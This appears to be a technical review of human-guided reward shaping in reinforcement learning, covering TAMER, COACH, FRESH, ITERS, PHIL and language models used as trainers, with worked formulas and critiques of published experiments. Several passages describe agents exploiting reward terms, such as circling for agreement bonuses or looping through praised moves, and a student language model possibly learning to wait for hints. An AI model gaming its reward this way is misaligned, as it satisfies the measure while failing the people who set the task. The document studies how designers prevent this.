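# Human-guided reward shaping for reinforcement-learning agents

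## What human-guided reward shaping is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Human-guided reward shaping uses human guidance to speed up that learning. A person watches the program and rates its actions, gives it advice or takes over the controls. The designer turns this guidance into an extra reward, positive or negative, which is added to the reward that defines the task. Many designers shrink the extra reward as training goes on, so that the finished program does not inherit the person's mistakes.

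The extra reward is useful because the reward that defines a task often arrives late and carries little information. In chess, an example used in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010), every move earns zero until the game ends, when a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1. A program that loses gets no hint about which moves lost the game. A person watching can supply that hint within seconds, because people judge a move by what they expect to follow from it. But people also make mistakes, get bored and settle for low standards, so Knox and Stone describe human ratings as rich but flawed, and the task's own reward as poor but flawless. "Flawless" is true only by definition, since the task reward determines which behaviour counts as best. Designers can still write down the wrong reward, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic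 Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, lists imperfect stand-ins for the real objective among the common problems in practical reward design.

### The learning problem

The agent is the program that learns. At each step it is in some state, such as a position on a map. It takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In mathematics, this setup is usually called a Markov decision process.

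Suppose a delivery robot can reach its customer by two routes, each three moves long. The third move earns a reward of 8 on the operator's familiar route and 10 on a new route. No other move earns a reward. The operator distrusts the new route and would turn back at every point on it. Turning back ends the run with no reward.

To compare the routes, the agent needs a single number for a whole run. That number is the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

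$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. For the robot, γ is 0.9. The familiar route has a return of 0.9² × 8 = 6.48, and the new route has a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.10. These are task returns, because they count only the reward that defines the job. The new route's task return is higher by 1.62, or 25%.

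An agent that learns by value can compare its options before a run ends. It keeps an estimate of the action value, Q(s, a), which is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. The value of a move therefore depends on the policy that follows it. If the robot will follow the new route to the end, the first move onto it is worth 8.10, the second 9 and the third 10. If the robot drives as the operator does, the first move is worth 0, because the robot will turn back at the next point. The operator's low opinion of the new route is therefore correct for the operator's own driving, but it underestimates the return from following the route to the end.

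Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, give the standard rule by which an agent improves these estimates, Q-learning:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state, and α, the learning rate, sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent has just found and what it expected. Suppose all the robot's estimates start at zero. The first time it completes the new route, only the value of the third move rises. The second move gains value on a later trip, and the first move on a trip after that. The robot therefore has to complete the new route several times before its estimates at the depot favor that route.

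A robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never make those trips. If it finds the familiar route first, that route looks better than anything untried, and the robot repeats it forever. The usual remedy is an exploration rate, ε, the small probability that the agent ignores its estimates and acts at random. With a rate of 0.1 and an even choice between two routes, a robot that favours the familiar route sets out on the new one about once in twenty runs, and it may still turn back before the end.

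A robot with cameras can encounter far too many states to keep a table of estimates, so neural networks are used instead. Many systems use two networks, an actor that holds the policy and a critic that estimates value. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to determine which of the actor's choices to make more likely. Many systems also keep a replay buffer, which stores the state, action, reward and next state from past steps so that the algorithm can reuse them repeatedly. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, store a human driver's steps in the same buffer as the agent's own, with a marker to tell them apart.

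### Adding to the task reward and replacing it

Reward shaping changes what the agent learns from by adding a term:

$$R' = R + wF$$

R is the task reward. F is the shaping term, which in human-guided schemes comes from ratings, advice or takeovers. The guidance weight w sets how much F counts. The agent trains on R′, but its designers judge it on R. If F gives the robot a bonus for every move that the operator would also make, the familiar route earns more reward during training than it did before, while its task return stays at 6.48. If the trained robot still takes that route because of those bonuses, it loses 1.62 in task return on every run, an outcome called lock-in.

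Bahrpeyma organises the theory of reward shaping around two questions that follow from the split between training and judging. The first is whether the best policy for R′ is also a best policy for R, and the second is whether R′ is easier to learn from. Mathematicians have answered the first for several well-defined kinds of shaping term. There is much less theory on the second, and each result tends to cover only one construction, so a designer who wants to know whether a given F will speed up learning usually has to run the experiment.

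Some designers replace the task reward instead of adding to it. Systems that learn from human preferences usually work this way. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A model learns to assign rewards to individual steps so that the totals for the clips predict the person's choices. The agent then trains on the model's rewards. The procedure is attractive because it can work with little human feedback. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues needed feedback amounting to as little as 1 per cent of the agent's actions. Developers of large language models use a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward model scores whole responses.

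Replacing the true reward with a learned one is simple to implement. In the experiments in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), a wrapper around a simulated environment gives the agent the reward model's prediction at every step instead of the true reward.

Whether a scheme adds to R or replaces it determines which guarantees it can offer. As long as R stays in the sum, it makes sense to ask whether F has changed the best policy, and the designer can lower w to zero so that the agent learns from R alone. Once R is gone, Bahrpeyma points out, there is no original problem whose best policy the substitute could preserve, unless the designer explicitly links the two. The agent must then be judged by some outside standard, such as fresh human judgements, and fading out the substitute would leave it with nothing to learn from. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because if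 w is so large that F outweighs R almost entirely, the agent is effectively training on a substitute.

### A short history

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* traces its first use to "How to Teach Animals", an article by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. A trainer shapes an animal by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour. Roboticists took up the idea in the 1990s, when Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti trained simulated and real robots by reinforcement learning in *Robot shaping* (1994). *Crawling Towards the Light*, Shalizi's review of their later book, notes that they borrowed both Skinner's word and the vocabulary of reinforcement. Meanwhile, in machine learning, "shaping" was coming to mean an extra reward added to the task's own. Such rewards could lead agents to the wrong behaviour, as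 when a bicycle-riding agent circled to collect bonuses for progress and never reached its goal. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they are differences in a potential attached to each state.

In the following decade, researchers began using reward from people who watched the agent live. Users of an online text world rewarded a software agent called Cobot, and Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal added human reward to task reward in a virtual kitchen. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a general method that learns to predict a person's live ratings and picks the actions with the highest predicted ratings. TAMER leaves out the task reward, so it is shaping in Skinner's sense but not in the narrower sense of adding a term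 to that reward. Knox and Stone combined human and task reward a year later, after seeing that agents trained on human ratings learned much faster at first but that many agents trained on the task reward overtook them with more practice.

Takeovers, in which a human operator takes control from the agent during training, are a more recent source. In 2018, William Saunders and colleagues had people block catastrophic actions in Atari games. Wu and colleagues let people take control of simulated cars and added a penalty for those moments to the reward. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) does much the same with a real robot arm that fits pegs into holes and routes a cable around an obstacle.

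### Three meanings of "decay"

Papers on human guidance use "decay" for three different things, and the formulas can look alike because two of them repeatedly multiply by a number below 1.

Decay usually means that the guidance weight falls as training proceeds. In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone add a model of human ratings to the task reward and multiply the model's weight by 0.98 after every episode (one complete run at the task). The weight halves in about 34 episodes and falls to 13 per cent of its starting value after 100. The model itself does not change, so the same action in the same state earns a smaller bonus in the hundredth episode than in the first. Knox and Stone want the human influence to fade so that the agent ends up with the same best policies as it would have had without a teacher.

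In takeover-based training, decay can instead describe how a penalty spreads backwards over the steps before the operator stepped in. Iavorskaia and colleagues change the rewards of the last I steps before a takeover to

$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - \lambda\rho^{\,i}, \qquad i = 0, \dots, I-1,$$

where t is the step just before the takeover, λ is the size of the largest penalty and ρ is at most 1. With λ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and a window of three steps, the last step before the takeover loses 1, the step before it loses 0.5 and the earliest loses 0.25. The penalties shrink because the further back a step lies, the less certain it is that the step helped to cause the trouble. In this formula λ does the job of the guidance weight, and ρ has nothing to do with the progress of training. If the designer keeps λ fixed, a takeover in the last hour of training costs the agent as much as one in the first.

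In the third usage, the reward depends on how much help the agent received. In *SocraticPO*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a language model on science questions. After a wrong answer, a teacher, here another language model rather than a person, offers a hint, and the student model tries again. A correct first answer earns a reward of 1. A correct answer on a later attempt earns the average reward of all earlier attempts in the same batch of questions. Suppose the student answers four of ten questions correctly on the first attempt. A correct second attempt then earns 0.4. If the student answers three of the remaining six correctly on that attempt, the sixteen attempts so far have earned a total of 5.2, so a correct third attempt earns 0.325. Liu and colleagues argue that if assisted answers earned the full reward, the student could learn to wait for the hint.

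This rule scales the task reward instead of adding a term to it. Liu and colleagues use it to get the student to stop relying on a teacher who is usually right, whereas Knox and Stone's falling weight protects the agent from a teacher who may be wrong. The reward for an assisted answer does not have to fall during training. A student that gets nine first answers out of ten right earns 0.9 for a correct second attempt, more than twice what the weaker student earned.

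## Turning ratings and advice into a reward

A rating reaches the computer as a key press at some moment, but the learning algorithm needs a number for each state and action. The designer therefore has to work out which action the person was judging, train a model to predict ratings for the steps that nobody rated, and decide how much weight to give those predictions relative to the task reward.

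### Collecting ratings and matching them to actions

The simplest interface has two keys, one for good and one for bad. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) map the keys to 1 and −1 and tell trainers that faster pressing means stronger feedback. Advice about what to do next has to be converted differently. Najar and Chetouani describe a 1992 system by Clouse and Utgoff that used an early agreement bonus, rewarding the agent for taking the action a person had proposed.

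People react late, and how much this matters depends on the speed of the task. TAMER agents learned two games. In Tetris the agent places less than one piece a second, so a trainer can rate each placement before the next. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, and a rating arrives several actions too late. Knox and Stone therefore treat the delay as random, with a probability density f, and give each recent step a share of the rating:

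$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Here step i began tᵢ seconds before the key press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it. Each step's share is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step, so the shares add up to 1. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assume that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds is equally likely. If the trainer presses a key just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The step before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

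There is no agreed delay between an action and its rating. Deep TAMER, a later version of TAMER, spreads each rating over everything the agent did from 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), trainers hover a mouse over a scale while they watch, so every moment gets a rating. The researchers then shift all the ratings back by a fixed amount, 2 seconds in a bowling game and 1 second in two maze games, which they chose after trying the tasks themselves. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by showing people recordings of the agent's play, slowed down if necessary. The person labels an action or a state as good or bad, says "not sure", or skips the rest of the recording. These labels are easier to match to actions, but the agent has to wait for them.

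### Predicting ratings and setting their weight

TAMER's original feedback model is linear. It describes each state and action by a list of features, x, and predicts the rating as a weighted sum, θ·x. When a rating h arrives, the algorithm combines the features of the recent steps according to their shares and corrects the weights:

$$\bar x = \sum_i c_i x_i, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(h - \theta\cdot\bar x)\,\bar x$$

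If the trainer presses nothing, the model stays as it is, because silence could mean that the trainer is satisfied, distracted or gone.

Knox and Stone had nine people train Tetris agents and nineteen train Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of the trainers for each game could not program. By their third game, the Tetris agents were clearing about 66 lines, while the other learning methods compared were clearing five or roughly none. Some of those methods did far better in the end, including a genetic algorithm that reached 586,103 lines a game after 3,000 games. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. In Mountain Car, the human-trained agents did better than a reinforcement-learning agent tuned for twenty episodes during the first five episodes, and about as well after that.

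In 2018, Garrett Warnell and colleagues replaced the linear model with a deep neural network, creating Deep TAMER, which could learn from screen images. The trainers also played the game themselves, and according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues the agent outperformed them, so people can apparently judge play that is better than their own.

A TAMER agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating, so its model only needs to rank the actions correctly. If the model predicts 0.2 for a good action and 0.1 for a bad one, the agent behaves just as it would with 20 and 10. That stops being true when the designer adds the prediction, Ĥ, to the task reward:

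$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + w\,\hat H(s,a)$$

Now the agent trades predicted ratings against task reward, and the size of the numbers matters. Take the delivery robot from the previous section, and suppose it earns a bonus b for each move that its operator would also make. The familiar route has three such moves, which raise its return during training from 6.48 to 6.48 + 2.71b. The new route earns no bonus and stays at 8.10. With b = 0.5 the new route is still ahead. With b = 0.6 the familiar route wins by a hair, although 0.6 looks small beside a delivery reward of 8 or 10. Designers usually find a workable weight by trial. (Adding Ĥ to the reward is only one way to combine TAMER with a task reward; others leave the reward alone and change how the agent chooses.)

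### Paying the agent for agreement

Xiao and colleagues built their agreement bonus for Bowling and Skiing, two Atari games that ordinary reinforcement-learning agents play badly because the points arrive late. One part of their feedback model estimates the probability that each action is the best one in the current state. A "good" label raises the probability of the labelled action, and a "bad" label shifts probability to the others. Another part estimates whether a state is good. Each part has ten output branches, called heads, trained on different random samples of the labels, so that disagreement among the heads can serve as a warning that the model is guessing. The bonuses are

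$$r_a = \mathbf{1}\big[a_t = \hat a\big]\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[c_a > 1-\beta_a\big]$$

$$r_s = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{next state predicted good}\big]\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[c_s > 1-\beta_s\big]$$

$$R' = R + 0.2\,r_a + 0.1\,r_s$$

Each bold 1 is 1 when the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and â is the predicted best action in the current state. The confidence c is 1 minus the standard deviation of the ten heads' predictions, and the thresholds β set how much disagreement the designer will accept. With β at 1.0 for actions and 0.02 for states, about 97 per cent of the action predictions and 85 per cent of the state predictions passed.

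The confidence formula for actions uses the standard deviation of the action numbers, which are arbitrary. If five heads predict action 1 and five predict action 2, the standard deviation is 0.53 and the prediction passes. If they split evenly between action 1 and action 4, it is 1.58 and the prediction fails, although the level of disagreement is the same. Anyone copying the formula should fix this. The share of heads that predict the winning action would be a better measure.

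The agents still played well. People gave 500 labels for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing before training began, and added more every 30 games. Over five runs, the Bowling agent averaged 187 points, compared with 70.5 for a standard deep reinforcement-learning agent, and beat a human expert by 21.4 per cent. The Skiing agent matched the expert. Labelling only actions worked almost as well as labelling both actions and states, but labelling only states failed. With one head instead of ten, the Bowling agent scored below the expert.

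It is less clear how much the combination with the task reward contributed. Deep TAMER, which ignores the game's points, scores about 180 in Bowling, so the human labels may account for most of the gain there. Skiing is better evidence that the combination helps, because the agent trained on both rewards beat a policy that only followed the feedback model. Xiao and colleagues kept the weights constant at 0.2 and 0.1 and say this worked well, but they show no runs with falling weights for comparison.

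Early in training, when there were few labels, some agents went round in circles to collect the bonus. An agent that collects both bonuses at every step receives 0.3 a step, which adds up to 0.3/(1 − 0.99) = 30 with a discount factor of 0.99, whereas a game reward counts for at most 1 because Xiao and colleagues clip it, as is usual for Atari. They added a penalty that cancels the bonus whenever the screen hardly changes from one step to the next. This catches an agent that stands still, but it could miss one that travels round a longer loop.

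### Penalising what a user marks as wrong

So far the task reward has been correct but delayed. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) addresses the case where the designer has specified the wrong reward. In its simplest example, a robot on a five-by-five grid gets 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for every step forward and 0 for turning. The robot learns to turn on the spot and never moves forward.

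Their method, ITERS, trains the agent in rounds. After each round the user sees the ten runs that score best under the current reward and marks any stretch of bad behaviour. The user can also explain the mark by pointing to a feature of the state, to the actions, or to a rule such as "more than five orders in a week". From each explained mark the program makes 10,000 artificial examples that keep the important part and randomise the rest. A neural network then learns to predict how often the user has marked behaviour of that kind. If C is the predicted count for the last l steps, the training reward is

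$$R'_t = R_t - \lambda\, C(s_{t-l}, a_{t-l}, \dots, s_t, a_t)$$

where λ is the guidance weight. Gajcin and colleagues print a plus sign but describe the term as a penalty, so the count has to enter as a negative number. The penalty grows when the user marks the same behaviour again in a later round, so a penalty that starts out too small can correct itself.

The designer still has to choose λ, and the best value varied widely. It was 0.1 on the grid, 0.5 in a stock-ordering task and 2 in a motorway simulation where the user disliked frequent lane changes. On the grid, doubling λ to 0.2 slowed learning, perhaps because the penalty began to apply to good actions too. With the best values of λ, the agents eventually behaved like agents trained on the correct reward. This took an average of 3 marked stretches on the grid and 4.34 in stock ordering, but 123.33 on the motorway, where cars can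 weave between lanes in many ways.

All the users were simulated by short programs that applied a fixed rule. Real people overlook things and change their minds, so they would probably need to mark more. The usual reason for fading out guidance also doesn't hold for ITERS, because the coded reward is wrong and an agent that went back to learning from it alone would again have an incentive to spin.

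### Scoring actions against social norms

A designer can also use a general model of acceptable behaviour, with no ratings of this particular agent. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, take a text classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. The classifier reads a description of an action and gives one score for "normative", meaning in line with social norms, and another for "non-normative". Al Nahian and colleagues worry that a sum of task reward and norm score would be hard to balance, so they multiply instead. They test two versions:

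$$R' = R \times L_{\text{norm}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R' = R \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\text{non-norm}})$$

The second version turns a positive reward negative when the classifier classifies the action as more wrong than right. It would also turn a negative task reward positive, so it suits only tasks without penalties.

The agents played three small text games. In one, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, either quickly, by beating an informant and shooting the robber, or slowly, by doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender. An agent trained on the task reward alone learned the quick way, while agents trained with either product almost always took the slow, peaceful one.

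Agents trained with either product hardly ever helped anyone in a game about a post-office clerk, who earns reward by stamping forms and forfeits the reward for one form each time he helps somebody. The norm score gave them no reason to help, because helping earns a task reward of zero, and zero times any score is zero. Adding the norm score to the task reward would have rewarded helping. In the third game, set on a playground, helping also earned no task reward but did not forfeit any, and agents trained with the first product chose normative actions about 40 per cent of the time. The clerk helped far more often when Al Nahian and colleagues left the reward unchanged and used the classifier to re-rank the agent's possible actions, but that agent earned only about 40 per cent of the highest task score observed.

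The classifier was also sensitive to wording. Online workers wrote three descriptions of each action in the games. With two sets of descriptions, the superhero strongly preferred the peaceful actions, but with the third, the classifier misjudged some actions and the superhero mixed peaceful and violent ones.

### Why ratings make poor rewards

A reinforcement-learning algorithm adds up rewards over time and is designed for rewards that follow a fixed rule. People's ratings are not well suited to being added up, and they don't reliably follow a fixed rule.

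James MacGlashan and colleagues argued in 2017 that people judge an action against what the agent usually does. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore treats a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

V is the agent's expected return from state s if it keeps following its current policy π. Suppose a trainer who knows both of the delivery robot's routes is rating it. At first the robot picks each route half the time, so its expected return is 7.29, and choosing the new route should get a rating of 8.10 − 7.29 = 0.81. Once the robot always takes the new route, its expected return is 8.10 and the same choice should get 0, so the trainer's praise stops once the robot has learned. A feedback model that treats these ratings as a fixed reward will predict different numbers for the same choice depending on when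 the trainer gave the ratings.

COACH avoids this by using the rating directly to update the actor:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here f is the rating and θ now stands for the policy's parameters. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. The agent does not add the rating to any future reward, so it has no reason to arrange its behaviour to collect more praise. But COACH works only if people rate this way. In MacGlashan and colleagues' tests with artificial feedback, an algorithm's success depended critically on whether it received the kind of feedback it assumed. Zhang and colleagues add in their survey that the kind of feedback can differ between tasks and trainers, and that instructions to the trainer can change it. A designer can check whether a trainer's ratings shift as the agent learns by showing the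 trainer the same clip early and late in training and comparing the ratings.

People also tend to give more praise than blame. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, showed how this can keep an agent from finishing its task. Their 2014 article measured the problem with agents that learned from human ratings alone, in a maze of 30 cells where the shortest path to the goal takes 19 moves. They found that 86.6 per cent of trainers created what they call a positive circuit, a loop of moves whose ratings add up to more than zero. Reaching the goal ends the run and with it the reward, so an agent that takes future reward into account does better by repeating the loop.

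If a trainer gives 1 for every move and the discount factor is 0.99, an agent that wanders forever collects 100, while an agent that walks straight to the goal collects about 17. With a discount factor of 0.5, both collect about 2, so the agent gains almost nothing by wandering. This is why Knox and Stone recommend heavy discounting for tasks that end at a goal. In their experiments, performance was best at low discount factors and fell sharply as the factor approached 1. Earlier researchers seem to have found the same thing by intuition, since most had used factors between 0.7 and 0.9 for human reward, and 0.9 is near the bottom of the usual range for coded rewards. TAMER uses a discount factor of zero. The trainer then has to judge every move, because the agent cannot work out a route from praise given only when it arrives.

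Heavy discounting is hard to use once a designer adds ratings to a task reward, because the sum has a single discount factor. A factor low enough to make the praise harmless would also make a win fifty moves away count for almost nothing. Najar and Chetouani describe avoiding this by treating a rating as immediate information about the action's value instead of adding it to the reward. This fits the argument by the psychologist Mark Ho and colleagues that people use praise and blame to communicate which action is right. On this view, a trainer who says "good" twice is repeating a message, so adding the two ratings together misinterprets the feedback.

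Knox and Stone's other remedy is to make the task continuous. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start and keeps collecting reward, so reaching the goal no longer cuts off its reward. In a continuous maze, agents did well at every discount factor below 1 that Knox and Stone tried. With a factor of 0.99, they could also learn where the goal was, which helps if the usual path is later blocked. But these agents updated their estimates for the whole maze about forty times per move. Most practical algorithms mainly update estimates for states near the agent, and when Knox and Stone limited updates this way, the surplus of praise caused problems even in the continuous task.

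The circling agents in FRESH suggest that the designer's formula can create the same trap without generous trainers. Xiao and colleagues' labellers gave only about one "good" rating for every five "bad" ones, but the formula gives a positive reward for approved actions and zero for the rest, so the reward could never be negative.

### Replacing the live trainer

GUIDE adds a person's live ratings to the task reward and trains a neural network to imitate those ratings, so that the agent can keep training after the person leaves. Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who had no experience of the tasks or the algorithm. Each rated an agent for ten minutes per task, and the network then supplied ratings for another ten. The tasks were a bowling game, a search for treasure in a maze and a game of hide-and-seek.

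In bowling, the ratings made little difference. In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than that of the same learning algorithm without human ratings, and it reached that algorithm's level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, its success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of an improved Deep TAMER, which had the same amount of human time but no task reward. People who did better on tests of skills such as mentally rotating shapes tended to train better agents.

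Fifty trainers is a large number for this field, where many studies have had fewer than ten, often including the designers. The evidence for the simulated trainer is weaker. Zhang and colleagues show examples of its ratings on new runs, but they do not report how the human-trained agents would have done with the task reward alone for the second ten minutes. The simulated trainer may also cause problems over longer periods, because if people rate relative to the agent's current skill, as MacGlashan and colleagues argue, it will keep applying the standards they used for a beginner.

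In *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Nazir and Banerjee (2025) try a language model as the trainer. They use Mistral 7B, a small general-purpose model, without any extra training. For each step of a simulated motorway drive, the model receives the state, the action, the reward and whether the car crashed. It judges whether the action was effective, which adds or subtracts 0.5, and whether the reward was appropriate, which adds or subtracts 0.2. In a second scheme, the model checks someone else's rating and replaces it if it looks biased. In one example, a step that ended in a crash had been rated 4.0, and the model changed the rating to −1.5.

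The "human" ratings in this study come from fixed rules. One set rewards sensible driving, one aggressive driving and one reckless driving. The scores on the motorway, where higher is better, were as follows:

| Source of the shaping term | Average reward per run |
|---|---|
| Sensible rules | 28.472 |
| Aggressive rules | 5.863 |
| Reckless rules | 1.840 |
| Language model | 28.472 |
| Aggressive rules, checked by the language model | 28.472 |
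| Feedback model trained on aggressive ratings | 29.431 |
| Feedback model trained on reckless ratings | 25.448 |

Nazir and Banerjee conclude that even minor bias can ruin an agent's performance and that a language model can replace human feedback. The aggressive rules cut the score by 94 per cent, but their bias was not minor. They can add as much as 6 to a single step, while the task gives 0.4 for good speed and 0.1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. Ratings that large would outweigh the task reward whatever their source.

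The three identical scores of 28.472 suggest that those agents learned the same behaviour. The language model's ratings therefore worked no worse than the sensible rules, but the study included no agent trained without a shaping term, so it cannot show whether either kind of rating helped. In a second task, where a robot arm reaches for a target, the language model's ratings led to a score of −11.6, compared with −38.2 for the sensible rules. The reckless rules also beat the sensible ones in this task, scoring −30.0, which casts doubt on the quality of the sensible rules.

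The bottom two rows of the table may be the most useful to a designer. Agents that received biased ratings directly drove badly, while agents that received them through a feedback model based on ITERS drove almost normally or better. Nazir and Banerjee think the model smooths out some of the bias as it generalises. They did not test that explanation, and a model that produced smaller numbers than the raw ratings would also have protected the agents.

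## Turning operator takeovers into a penalty

When an operator takes over, the agent's last few actions have led to a situation the operator would not accept, and the operator's next few actions show a way out. A designer can penalize the agent for the actions that led to the takeover and train it to imitate what the operator did next.

The timing of a takeover can be a more useful signal than the operator's actions during it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The braking is a poor demonstration, because a car that copied it would keep driving into danger and stopping at the last moment. From the timing, the agent can learn to avoid such situations altogether. People also generally find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well.

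The agent can also learn from the steps where the operator does nothing. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) assume that whatever the agent does without being stopped is "good enough", and that a takeover marks a bad state and shows a near-optimal path back to a good one. Their method turns these judgements into constraints on the agent's action values, and a car trained this way learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of expert driving. But if the operator lets the agent take two different routes, this shows only that both are good enough, not which is better.

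### Blocking catastrophes in Atari

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play slowed-down Atari games and blocked any catastrophic action before it reached the game. The game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over. The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong, where a catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, or in Space Invaders, where it meant shooting their own barriers. In Road Runner, where it meant dying on the first level, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

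Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty but were not blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded the best score the agents ever achieved, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agents kept causing catastrophes anyway, so the penalty could not replace an operator who can stop the agent. The Pong agents failed because an agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops receiving the penalty, and further training gradually makes it forget to stay away. Even the agent that was blocked from entering the zone still tried to enter about 0.012 times per game. That rate fell to 0.003 when the researchers switched off learning, and to zero when the agent also always took its most probable action.

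Watching the agent takes a lot of human time, and it takes more as the agent improves because catastrophes become rarer. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, and the network needed 120 examples of catastrophes. These turned up once in 166 observations, so collecting them took about four and a half hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid the zone would have attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

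In 2018, Fan Wang and colleagues applied operator takeovers to robot navigation. According to Wu and colleagues, the operator's action replaced the agent's, the agent received a penalty, and an additional training objective moved its policy closer to the operator's actions. Many later systems use variants of this method.

### A penalty as large as a crash

Wu and colleagues call their own version PHIL, for "prioritized human-in-the-loop". Its training reward is

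$$R'_t = R_t - p\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\text{operator drives at } t \text{ and agent drove at } t-1\big]$$

with p set to 10. A crash also costs 10, and completing the drive earns 10. (Wu and colleagues print a minus sign in front of a penalty that they set to −10, which taken literally would pay the agent for takeovers. Their algorithm listing adds the −10, and that is the version to copy.)

The penalty applies only to the first step of a takeover. Operators tend to keep control for a while after the danger has passed, so only the first step is sure to have been critical. Penalizing every step would also make the total penalty depend on how long the operator keeps control. The simulated car acts every 0.1 seconds, so a two-second takeover would incur a penalty of 200 instead of 10, all of it for actions the agent is supposed to copy.

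PHIL does not completely avoid that conflict, because it penalizes the operator's first step rather than the agent's last one. The agent's last action becomes less attractive only indirectly, when the critic lowers its value estimate for the state that action led to. Luo and colleagues penalize the agent's last action directly.

The agent learns from the operator's driving through a cloning loss, the squared difference between the operator's action and the one the actor would have chosen. Training reduces this loss on the operator's steps. On the agent's own steps, it pushes the actor towards actions to which the critic assigns high values.

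PHIL also changes how often the algorithm reuses each stored step. Ordinary prioritised replay favours steps that surprised the critic. PHIL adds a term for the operator's steps:

$$\text{priority} = |u| + e^{\,Q(s,a^H)-Q(s,\pi(s))}$$

Here u is the surprise, the bracketed difference in the Q-learning rule, and a^H is the operator's action. (A tiny constant, omitted here, keeps every priority above zero.) The algorithm picks each step with probability proportional to its priority raised to the power 0.6. Suppose u is 0.5. If the critic values the operator's action 2 points above the agent's, the algorithm replays that step about five times as often as one of the agent's own steps with the same surprise. If the critic values it 2 points below, the algorithm replays the step only about 15 per cent more often. Bad demonstrations therefore get little extra replay, provided the critic values them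 well below the agent's own actions.

Wu and colleagues tested PHIL on two simulated driving tasks. In one, the agent works the pedals while turning left across traffic that will not yield, and in the other it steers through a motorway jam. A model trained on human driving stood in for the operator so that every method received the same guidance. Each method had five training runs. PHIL matched its rivals' best average reward in under 50 episodes on the left turn and their best distance in 220 episodes in the jam.

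The trained agents then drove each scenario 50 times. The table gives the average distance, in metres, that they drove before crashing or reaching the end of the course, which was about 21 metres long for the left turn and 80 for the jam. The two comparison methods are adapted from earlier ones, the first by Wang and colleagues and the second by Saunders and colleagues.

| Driver | Left turn | Left turn, new traffic | Jam | Jam, new traffic |
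|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHIL | 21.28 | 21.29 | 80.15 | 77.29 |
| Penalty and cloning | 20.37 | 19.46 | 79.26 | 78.39 |
| Penalty without cloning | 20.87 | 19.90 | 76.27 | 73.57 |
| Model of the human driver | 20.70 | 20.90 | 80.11 | 75.15 |

PHIL did better than the model used to train it, although by only four centimetres in the ordinary jam. On the left turn, its distances hardly varied, while the other drivers sometimes crashed early. It came second in the jam with new traffic.

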